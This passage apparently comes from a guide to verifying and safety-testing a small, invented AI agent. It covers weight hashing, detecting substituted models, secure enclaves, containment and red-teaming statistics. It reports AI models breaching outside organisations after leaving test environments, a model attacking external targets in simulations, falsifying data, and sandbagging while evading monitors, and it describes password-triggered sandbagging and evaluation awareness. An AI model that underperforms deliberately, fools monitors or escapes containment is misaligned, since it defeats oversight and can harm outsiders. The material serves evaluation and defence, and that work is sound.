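SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The assessor of the invented project should hash the weights, scaffold code, prompts and settings on arrival, compare the hashes with the developer's list, and print them in the report. The agent's stored notes change with every session, so the assessor should also hash a starting set and restore it before each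 run. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

The developer can also add a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those files, and can check whether a copy downloaded later from another website is the approved version. The signature does not prove that the developer trained the model, because people can sign weights they copied from someone else. If the developer rents the model, the assessor has no weights to hash and can only record the model's name, version and test dates, unless the provider offers hardware attestation (a signed record from the chip of what software it is running).

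**Rebuilding from source.** The assessor installs the scaffold on an empty computer from the developer's written instructions, without the developer's help. If the agent then works only on the developer's laptop, something is missing from the disclosed system.

Checking where the weights came from takes more work. Repeating the invented project's fine-tuning would cost about $175, more than the $100 set aside for chip time. If the developer saved the full training state 90 per cent of the way through, the assessor could repeat the last tenth for about $17.50. The new weights probably won't match exactly, because chips working in parallel can round numbers differently between runs, so the assessor should compare how the two versions behave. The assessor can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones. Light fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a large difference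 would suggest that the developer has named the wrong base model. People raised a similar question about Reflection 70B, which some thought performed more like Llama 3 than Llama 3.1.

**Network isolation.** The assessor disconnects the rebuilt system from the internet and repeats some of the tasks. The invented agent needs the web for many of its jobs, so the assessor can store copies of a few websites on the same machine. If the agent's success rate falls sharply, the log of blocked connections should show what it was trying to reach. A scaffold around a rented model can't run offline, but the assessor can block every address except the provider's and pay for the model through a new account. The provider's bill will then show which model was used.

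If the public will use the agent on the developer's server, the assessor needs to know whether that server runs the same model as the assessor's copy. The assessor can send the same prompts to both and test whether the replies could plausibly have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with four Llama models and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A difference does not prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its text.

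*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that can detect a server that swaps models only some of the time. The tester needs the weights of the claimed model, and uses them to measure how improbable each reply from the server is under that model:

z = (actual improbability − expected improbability) ÷ standard deviation

Here, a reply's improbability is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gave its tokens. Honest servers use different settings, which tend to shift the scores of all replies together, so the method first finds the temperature (a setting for how randomly a model chooses words) that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about one in 740 replies from an honest server would score that high. In practice, the tester sets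 the alarm threshold by simulating honest servers with many different settings.

The method needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and a few minutes of computing. In simulated audits, it wrongly flagged servers running the claimed model at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute model produced a tenth of the replies, the method detected it in at least 69 per cent of audits in 13 of 16 test conditions. In one condition, the substitute was an older version of the same model, and the method never detected it. Two earlier methods, including one adapted from Gao and colleagues, detected no substitutes when a tenth of the replies were substituted, but this comparison was TokenRhythm's test of its own method.

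A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the claimed model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. The assessor should therefore use ordinary-looking requests from accounts the developer can't identify.

**Fresh test items.** The assessor writes new tasks after recording the hashes, so the developer can't train the system on them and substitute new weights unnoticed. Rewording old questions is not enough. The Decoder reported that Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, pointed out during the Reflection dispute that developers can inflate scores by training on paraphrases of test questions. New tasks may also be harder, so if the fine-tuned system scores 60 per cent on the old tasks and 40 per cent on the new ones, the assessor should run the base model on both sets. A similar drop in the base model's score would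 suggest that the new tasks are harder. Little or no drop would suggest that the fine-tuned system was trained on the old ones.

### Separating the base model, the fine-tuning and the scaffold

The invented developer claims that the system can complete 60 out of 100 office tasks and credits the fine-tuning. To check both points, the volunteer tests four combinations on the same 100 new tasks. A bare language model can't fill in a web form, so the comparison needs a minimal scaffold that has the same tools but none of the developer's prompts or memory. Suppose the results are:

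| Model | Minimal scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22 | 41 |
| Fine-tuned model | 25 | 47 |

The developer's scaffold adds 19 tasks to the base model's score and 22 to the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning adds 3 tasks with the minimal scaffold and 6 with the developer's. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore comes from the scaffold.

The volunteer also needs to know whether the fine-tuning helped. Suppose that, with the developer's scaffold, the fine-tuned model completed 12 tasks that the base model failed, and failed six that the base model completed. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 24 per cent of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuning improved performance, and the volunteer would need a larger one to find out.

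The result also counts against the claim of 60 per cent, since a system with that true success rate would complete 47 or fewer out of 100 tasks less than 1 per cent of the time. The new tasks might be harder than the developer's, which is another reason to run the base model on both sets.

The experiment needs 400 runs of six minutes each. Done one after another, they would take 40 hours, which is all the chip time in the budget. If the scaffold works partly by making repeated attempts, the volunteer should allow the minimal version the same number. Otherwise, the volunteer could mistake the effect of extra computing for better design.

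A scaffold may also work with other models. Chollet and colleagues report that a scaffold from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. According to Poetiq, it brought similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5. If the invented developer publishes its scaffold, users may connect it to a much stronger model, and the assessor's findings about the original combination would not apply to the new one.

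The same approach can work for other kinds of project. For a scaffold around a rented model, the assessor compares the developer's scaffold with a minimal one. For a new architecture, the assessor compares the model with a standard one of the same size trained on the same data, as ARC Prize did with HRM. For the model trained from scratch in the earlier example, a second training run would cost another $50,000, so a lone developer would probably have to compare much smaller versions.

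### What a high score leaves untested

A verified benchmark score shows that a system can do the tasks in the test, but it does not measure whether the system is safe. Land's system solved difficult grid puzzles, which included no harmful requests to refuse and no private data to leak. Greater ability can make a system more dangerous, because an agent that completes more office tasks can probably also complete more of a fraudster's tasks.

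In the invented project, the fine-tuning had little measurable effect on ability, but it may still have weakened the base model's refusals. The volunteer could send the same 50 harmful requests to all four combinations. If the base model refused 45 of them and the fine-tuned model only 12, the fine-tuning would have made the system much less safe without clearly changing its office-task score. A low score can also mislead, because a system may deliberately underperform.

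## Setting up secure access and contained tests

An assessor needs a machine that the developer doesn't control in order to rebuild the system, cut its network connection and give it unseen tasks. Some developers will refuse to hand over a copy of the model for this, so the two sides first have to agree on where it will run. They also have to make sure that an agent under test can't affect anyone outside the test.

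### Five ways to give access

The costs below assume, as before, 40 hours of chip time at $2.50 an hour and a specialist who charges $100 an hour. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents neither side can read.

| Way | Who could cheat | Who could leak | Cost for the invented project |
|---|---|---|---|
| API run by the developer | The developer, by swapping the model or preparing answers | The developer, who sees every question | $100 of chip time |
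| Visit to the developer's machine | The developer, by preparing the machine beforehand | The developer, if the machine keeps the questions; the assessor, by copying files | Eight hours of travel would cost $800 |
| Copy on the assessor's hardware | The developer, by handing over a different version | The assessor, or anyone who breaks into the assessor's computer | A memory stick and $100 of chip time |
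| Secure enclave | The developer, by loading a different version | Neither side, unless the hardware or software fails | About $118 of chip time, plus hours of setting up |
| Public release | The developer, but only until others repeat the tests | Everybody already has the weights | $100 of chip time, and no way to recall the model |

Under any of these arrangements, the developer could supply a safer version than the one the public will use, so the assessor should record hashes of the version tested. The assessor could also misreport the results, and public release makes that easiest to discover.

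Testing through an API protects the weights, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer receives the questions in plain text and could train the next version on them, even by accident. Charnock and colleagues describe a stronger kind of API that lets an assessor use some grey-box and white-box tools without receiving the weights. Large companies can build one, but a developer working alone might spend longer building it than the whole assessment takes.

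A visit suits a developer willing to show everything but not to let a copy leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for laboratories, in which a few members of the audit team go on site to read the most sensitive material. The assessor should assume any questions typed into the developer's machine are no longer secret.

### A memory stick and a contract

White-box access can be much easier for a small project than for a laboratory. The invented model's 16 gigabytes of weights fit on a memory stick, and the model runs on a single H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, also stored at 16 bits each, would take up 2 terabytes and need at least 25 H100s just to hold its weights.

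Laboratories also have more to lose than the hypothetical developer, who spent about $175 fine-tuning a public model and intends to publish the result anyway. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret.

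Once the assessor has the copy, however, the developer's only protection may be a contract. Encrypting the memory stick helps if it gets lost in the post, but the assessor needs the password and can then make any number of copies. The contract can name the machine on which the model may run and set a date for deleting the model, but the developer can't check that the assessor has kept no other copy.

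In the invented project, a leak might do the most harm to other people, if the model repeats private emails from its fine-tuning data. A developer who spent $50,000 training a new architecture from scratch would also risk losing that investment, and so would have a better reason to insist on a visit or an enclave.

### How a secure enclave works

An enclave is useful when the developer won't release the weights and the assessor won't reveal the questions. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the enclave's chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip.

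Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A technician at the cloud company who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data. Both sides can use attestation to check that the enclave is running the software they agreed to.

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, an evaluation runs as follows:

1. One side rents the enclave. Its only special privilege is that it can switch the enclave off.
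2. Each side asks for a signed hash and checks that the signature is genuine and recent and that the hash matches the agreed software.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the assessor uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if a program confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
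5. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude, or if the approved software has a flaw that lets data out. Users also have to trust the manufacturer about the lowest layers of the chip's software, which are not public.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, a public model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

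The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the participants spent about 96 per cent of the time preparing and approving the computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect either organisation's real secrets.

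A test with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had made its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model available in an enclave with one H100 chip. AVERI tested the model with unreleased questions from MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, while Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

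The arrangement still required considerable trust in Google. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's signatures. A lone developer who rents an enclave from a cloud company would not control the verification in this way.

### What an enclave costs in speed

Encryption slows a model down, and measurements of how much vary widely. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5 per cent from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent on H100 chips.

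*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports the closest match to the invented project. A 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 produced 1,459 tokens a second outside the enclave and 1,239 inside it. With that slowdown, 40 hours of testing would take 47 hours and, at the same hourly price, cost about $118 instead of $100.

Configuration may affect performance more than the choice of chip does. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips with careful settings, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in enclaves. A beginner should probably plan for the larger loss.

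### Attestable audits

Outsiders still have to take the score from an ordinary enclave test on trust. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the enclave sign a record linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log. If the developer later runs the model in an enclave too, each reply can carry a signature showing that it came from the model that received that score.

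The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size as the invented one, on ordinary processors inside an enclave. The model fit only when compressed to 4 bits per weight, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second. An uncompressed copy on a graphics chip outside an enclave produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a difference of about 48 times that came mostly from using ordinary processors.

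That speed is tolerable for short tests. Fifty harmful requests with 300-token replies would take a little over two hours and cost less than a dollar. But it is far too slow for the 400 office-task runs described earlier, which would take about 50 days if each used 20,000 tokens.

Compression also lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly on a test of general knowledge, from 58.9 per cent to 51.4 per cent. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a model of this size would not need to be compressed in an enclave with a graphics chip.

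### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of the hardware protections of an enclave. The developer runs a computation and produces a file that other people can use to check that the result is correct without seeing the secret inputs, in this case the weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a proof for auditing language models. The assessor and the developer first agree on the model's architecture and on a formula for scoring it. The developer then publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The assessor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer computes the score, and the proof shows that the committed weights produce that score on those texts.

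For a text of 512 tokens, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The assessor could check it in less than half a second. Committing to the weights took roughly two minutes per billion parameters, or 17 to 19 minutes for a model the size of the invented one. But Liang and colleagues obtained these times by adding up measurements of separate components on synthetic inputs, so a complete audit could take longer.

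This method suits questions with a numerical answer, such as the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply. Proving that the model wrote a long answer can take far longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier system would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a few randomly chosen paths through the model's calculations. The method is good at detecting a substantially different model, but it isn't zero-knowledge because it reveals some of the model's internal values.

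These proofs also don't hide the questions from the developer, so the assessor would need new questions for the next version of the model. Wang (2026) states this limit in *NanoZK*, and it also applies to Liang and colleagues' method. A proof that a score is correct can't show that the test was good, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

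### What a small project can use now

The hypothetical developer should give the assessor a copy of the weights. The assessor's questions then stay private without special technology, because they never leave the assessor's machine. An enclave is useful for this only if the developer refuses to hand over a copy.

If the developer does refuse, an enclave with one H100 is technically feasible, since cloud companies rent them and 16 gigabytes of weights fit easily. The extra chip time costs little, but ten hours of a specialist's help with the setup would cost $1,000, about a fifth of the people budget. The invented agent also needs websites and a mailbox, so the assessor would have to simulate them inside the enclave.

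Zero-knowledge proofs of this size are still research prototypes, so a lone developer shouldn't plan an assessment around them. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' assets, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, which may eventually make enclaves easier to use.

The research group EleutherAI and OpenMined used the software behind the enclave pilots to let outsiders examine a language model's non-public training data without revealing it. A similar setup could be used to search for leaked personal details in the invented project.

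### Why a test needs containment

In 2026, several companies discovered that models had left their tests and reached real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after reaching the internet from or through a test environment run by another company. The models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

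Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, reported that Irregular, which tests models for Meta, had accidentally given a Meta model internet access. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not broken out of a sealed environment. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agent got onto the internet on its own through an unknown flaw.

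An 8-billion-parameter model is much less likely to break into anything. But the invented agent could harm a stranger just by using its tools, for example by emailing a real person during a test or submitting an order with a saved payment card.

### Five controls for the invented agent

The assessor should block all outgoing connections by default, using a firewall that the agent has no permission to change. Before the first run, and after every change to the settings, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the test and confirm that the attempt fails. Instructing the agent to stay inside the test does not replace these controls. Telling it that everything it encounters is simulated could increase the risk, because it would have less reason to be careful if it reached a real website.

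The agent should have new accounts, invented personal data and no administrator rights. If a task needs a paid service, the assessor can use a prepaid account with a small balance. Without that limit, an agent stuck in a loop that makes one request a second at one cent each would spend $360 in a ten-hour night.

The system should record every tool call and blocked connection, and store the record where the agent can't alter it. Someone also has to read it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company began its review on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure. It identified all three incidents by the next day. The assessor of a small project can read the log after each session, starting with the agent's attempts to make connections it shouldn't.

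The assessor needs a way to stop the run from outside the agent, such as shutting down the virtual machine, because asking the agent to stop relies on its cooperation. They should test this once in the middle of a harmless task and check that no scheduled message or second copy of the program remains. A timer can also end the run automatically if nobody renews it, for example because the only supervisor has fallen asleep.

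**Agreement on damage.** Before testing starts, the developer and the assessor should agree in writing who is responsible for what. The assessor could reasonably be responsible for the network, and the developer for any live account or password left in the files. The agreement should also cover who will notify anyone affected, and how soon. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and said of a test environment it didn't run, "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone."

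A contract between the two sides doesn't prevent an injured stranger from suing either of them, and a developer without a company may be personally liable. Insurance may not cover such a claim, because insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve these requests. Both sides should therefore ask their insurers in writing whether the test is covered. The paper also proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but assessors can't rely on that protection while it is only a proposal.

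### Where the copies are

Containing the test does little good if somebody can take a copy of the model from the developer's desk. The assessor requested a list of the copies, and it can also help the developer decide which ones are still needed.

| Location | Who could take the copy | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer | A burglar, or someone who controls malicious software on it | Disk encryption; a separate computer for the project |
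| Backup drive | A visitor or anyone else in the home | Encryption and a locked drawer |
| Online folder or private repository | Anyone who obtains the account password | Two-step login; no automatic copying |
| Rented chip server | The provider's staff, or anyone with the login key | Deletion after training; an enclave |
| Assessor's or helper's computer | Its owner, or anyone who breaks into it | A deletion date; as few copies as possible |

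A home set-up can protect the weights quite well against ordinary theft. If a burglar takes an encrypted computer that is switched off and has a strong password, the files are almost certainly unreadable. Encryption does not protect them while the developer is logged in, because a malicious program can then read whatever the developer can. AI developers often install software packages written by strangers, and a single malicious package would be enough to expose the weights.

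The model's small size also makes it easier to steal. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could upload 16 gigabytes in about 21 minutes, whereas a 2-terabyte model would take about 44 hours, which gives a laboratory more chance of noticing. A lone developer has no security team watching the network at night, and no home set-up is likely to stop a determined government or skilled criminal group. Even Anthropic regards enclave technology as only one component of protecting its weights.

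For the invented project, tampering is a greater danger than theft, since the weights will soon be public. Someone who took over the developer's account could replace the download with a version that steals users' passwords. Checking the hash would reveal the change. The developer should keep the private signing key on a separate device, since anyone who stole it could sign the altered files.

These priorities would change if the assessor found that the fine-tuned model could do something seriously dangerous that the base model couldn't. A locked drawer would then be poor protection, and the developer should cancel the release, ask everyone who has a copy to delete it, and consider whether there is any good reason to keep the last copy.

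## Testing without the weights or the training data

An assessor who has a copy of the system, or just an account on the developer's server, can start by sending inputs and examining the outputs, as any user can. If the system is a scaffold around a rented model, the assessor can do little other testing of the model. The invented developer hands over the weights, but the assessor should still begin with black-box tests because they need few resources and exercise the whole agent as strangers will use it. These tests can show that a system has a dangerous capability, but they are much worse at ruling one out.

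### Running the tests

The assessor first chooses a few harms and writes a definition of each that should be clear enough for two people to apply it and get the same answer. For the invented agent, the harms might be revealing stored notes to a stranger, obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and writing a convincing phishing email. "Reveals stored notes" could mean that an outgoing message contains any of ten made-up facts the assessor planted in the notes. The assessor should also decide before the first run which results would count against release.

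The assessor can save time by using public test sets. AdvBench, for example, contains 520 harmful requests, some of which would suit the phishing question. But no public set was written for this agent's notes and tools, so the assessor has to build tests for them, perhaps using a hundred fake web pages that each hide a different malicious instruction.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the system to show the most it can do. The assessor gives it clear instructions, worked examples, the tools a real user would have, and several attempts. This is harder with a rented model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a provider's filters can hide a model's capabilities, and that request limits can leave evaluators with too few results to draw statistical conclusions. An assessor who can read the model's written reasoning has a better chance of telling whether it refused a task or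 was unable to do it.

In red-teaming, a person or a program tries to make the system fail and changes tactics after each reply. Attackers can also develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that this method has produced some of the most effective attacks on leading systems. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so it makes sense to count a system as safe only if it resists every attempt in a series. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is 64 per cent.

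An assessor can learn more from a skilled attacker than from a long list of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) imagines an attack that would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous system and once in ten against a safe one. A failure of that attack is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that all fail to trigger a one-in-a-thousand fault. An attack that works equally well on safe and dangerous systems doesn't help the assessor distinguish them. These rates are illustrative, but an assessor could estimate real ones by trying the same attack on models with known weaknesses.

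The scoring rule also affects the result, because the same replies will include more failures under a strict rule than under a lenient one. If a program does the scoring, a person should read a sample of the replies it marked harmless.

Finally, the assessor runs the same tests on the base model alone. If it writes phishing emails as good as the agent's, the fine-tuning did not add that ability. The agent may still be more dangerous, since it can also send them.

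### What a failure proves

One reproduced failure is enough to show that a system can fail in that way. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the model in simulations of difficult hacking exercises. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as planting harmful code in open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

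The institute found the second result because it ran enough tests. At a rate of 2 attacks in 500 runs, a tester who stopped after 50 runs would have had about an 82 per cent chance of seeing none, and might have concluded that the clearer instruction had solved the problem.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5 per cent:

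(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 trials produce no failures, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with up to about 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 trials can't show that.

The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to a behaviour that appears in response to one prompt in a million.

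| Clean independent trials | Upper 95% bound | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 | 0.005% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Fewer than 1 | 95% |

An assessor who sends 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss a trigger that appears in about one prompt in a million. If the public later sends the system 100,000 prompts a day, someone will hit the trigger about once every ten days. If the trigger is a phrase that someone planted deliberately, they can use it whenever they like.

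A small project can afford millions of trials. At the speed measured earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model outside an enclave, three million replies of 300 tokens each would take about 171 hours and cost about $430. But a program would have to write nearly all the prompts and score nearly all the replies, and three million variations on a few themes would not be a random sample of what people ask.

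Black-box tests of a practical size can provide strong evidence about frequent failures but very little about rare ones. By Kaur's formula, a run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. If the assessor sends 30 requests ten times each, the 300 replies may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would raise the bound to 10 per cent. The report also has to state the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0 per cent doesn't establish that there were no failures unless readers know the number of trials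 and how the figure was rounded. Astra's two failures in 500 runs, for example, would be 0 per cent when rounded to a whole number.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a limited set of prompts to predict failures in a much larger set. They estimated the probability that each prompt would cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did, because a prompt that the model refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in the larger set.

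One method tests a small set of prompts to forecast the risk among a much larger set. With 900 prompts used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across tests of the worst prompt, it underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, so it would be little help with a secret phrase that resembles nothing in the test. Most of the experiments used output probabilities. An assessor without them has to send each prompt many times, which costs more.

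### Weak elicitation

A system may give a harmless reply only because the assessor asked badly, and none of this arithmetic accounts for that. In the invented office-task test, the same fine-tuned model completed 25 tasks with a minimal scaffold and 47 with the developer's. An assessor who had tried only the minimal scaffold would have underestimated the number of tasks the model could complete by almost half.

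A prompt that works well on one model may work poorly on another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, and scored the answers by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the same prompts for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the score by up to 0.08. Some prompts that worked well on one model did little better than guessing on others.

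An assessor of a fine-tuned model should therefore try prompts other than those that worked best on the base model. The report should also describe how much effort the assessor put into elicitation, since failing to get attack code from the agent is weak evidence that it can't write any if the assessor asked only once.

### Sandbagging

A system can also sandbag, which means performing below its true ability in a test, whether through its own strategy or its developer's design. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two.

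In the main game, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. Random guessing would have done better on average. The team had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting, and the honest models looked suspicious because of odd habits such as using double negatives. The sandbaggers were hardest to spot when they had learned to imitate a weaker model's real answers, including its mistakes.

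With ten models and one team of testers, the game can't give a general detection rate. The first team also trained the sandbagging in deliberately, which may make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. But deliberate training is quite close to the case of a dishonest lone developer. The invented developer could not pay a specialist for anything like 160 hours, and a clumsy attempt would be easier to catch. In a practice game with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagging model.

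An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to plan such a deception by itself, but it might still underperform because of a training mistake. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model to stop refusing may remove only its open refusals, so that it gives deliberately weak answers instead.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, and could evade even monitors designed to detect this. Its written reasoning is also easier to manipulate than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. An assessor of a scaffold built on a model like this should not treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the system tried its best.

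### Evaluation awareness

Models can often recognise a test. The 12 models that Li and colleagues studied scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling test conversations from real ones, and within each closed model family the newest model scored highest. Four open models scored 0.78 to 0.81. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well models can detect a test when prompted, not how often they consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks.

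Outside assessors have already had to discount results because models seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Given that and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

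Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The second result is more relevant to the invented project, so the problem may be smaller there, but this would need to be tested. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its actions have no consequences may take risks it would avoid with real people. The UK institute could not tell how far this explained Astra's simulated attacks.

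One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to its last step, and had Astra produce a new final step with simulated tools. A judge model comparing these with the originals picked the simulated version as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of these runs, much less than in Apollo's tests, although the tasks were also different. The assessor of the invented project can do something similar with the developer's logs from the past 30 days, after replacing the private details.

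### Questions the model has seen before

Memorised questions can distort a safety test as well as a test of ability. If a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse every request in a public test set, the model may refuse those requests and little else. An assessor without the training data can't check it for the test questions.

New requests can reveal whether an agent has only learned to refuse the published ones, just as new tasks can reveal memorization in a test of ability. If a hypothetical agent refused 48 of 50 published requests but only 31 of 50 new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the published wording. OpenAI guards against a related problem by taking half the prompts in some of its tests from an automated attacker that it did not use in training.

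### Long runs and accumulated memory

Short tests can miss faults that build up over a long run. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious mistake at each step, a 20-step test will reveal one about 2 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step run will contain at least one about 63 per cent of the time. These figures assume that every step is equally risky, but later steps may be riskier because the agent is working from its own earlier errors.

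Memory also makes the invented agent harder to test. Every run starts from the same restored notes, so the assessor doesn't see how the agent behaves after its notes change. After six months, they might include a false claim about its user or an instruction copied from a malicious web page.

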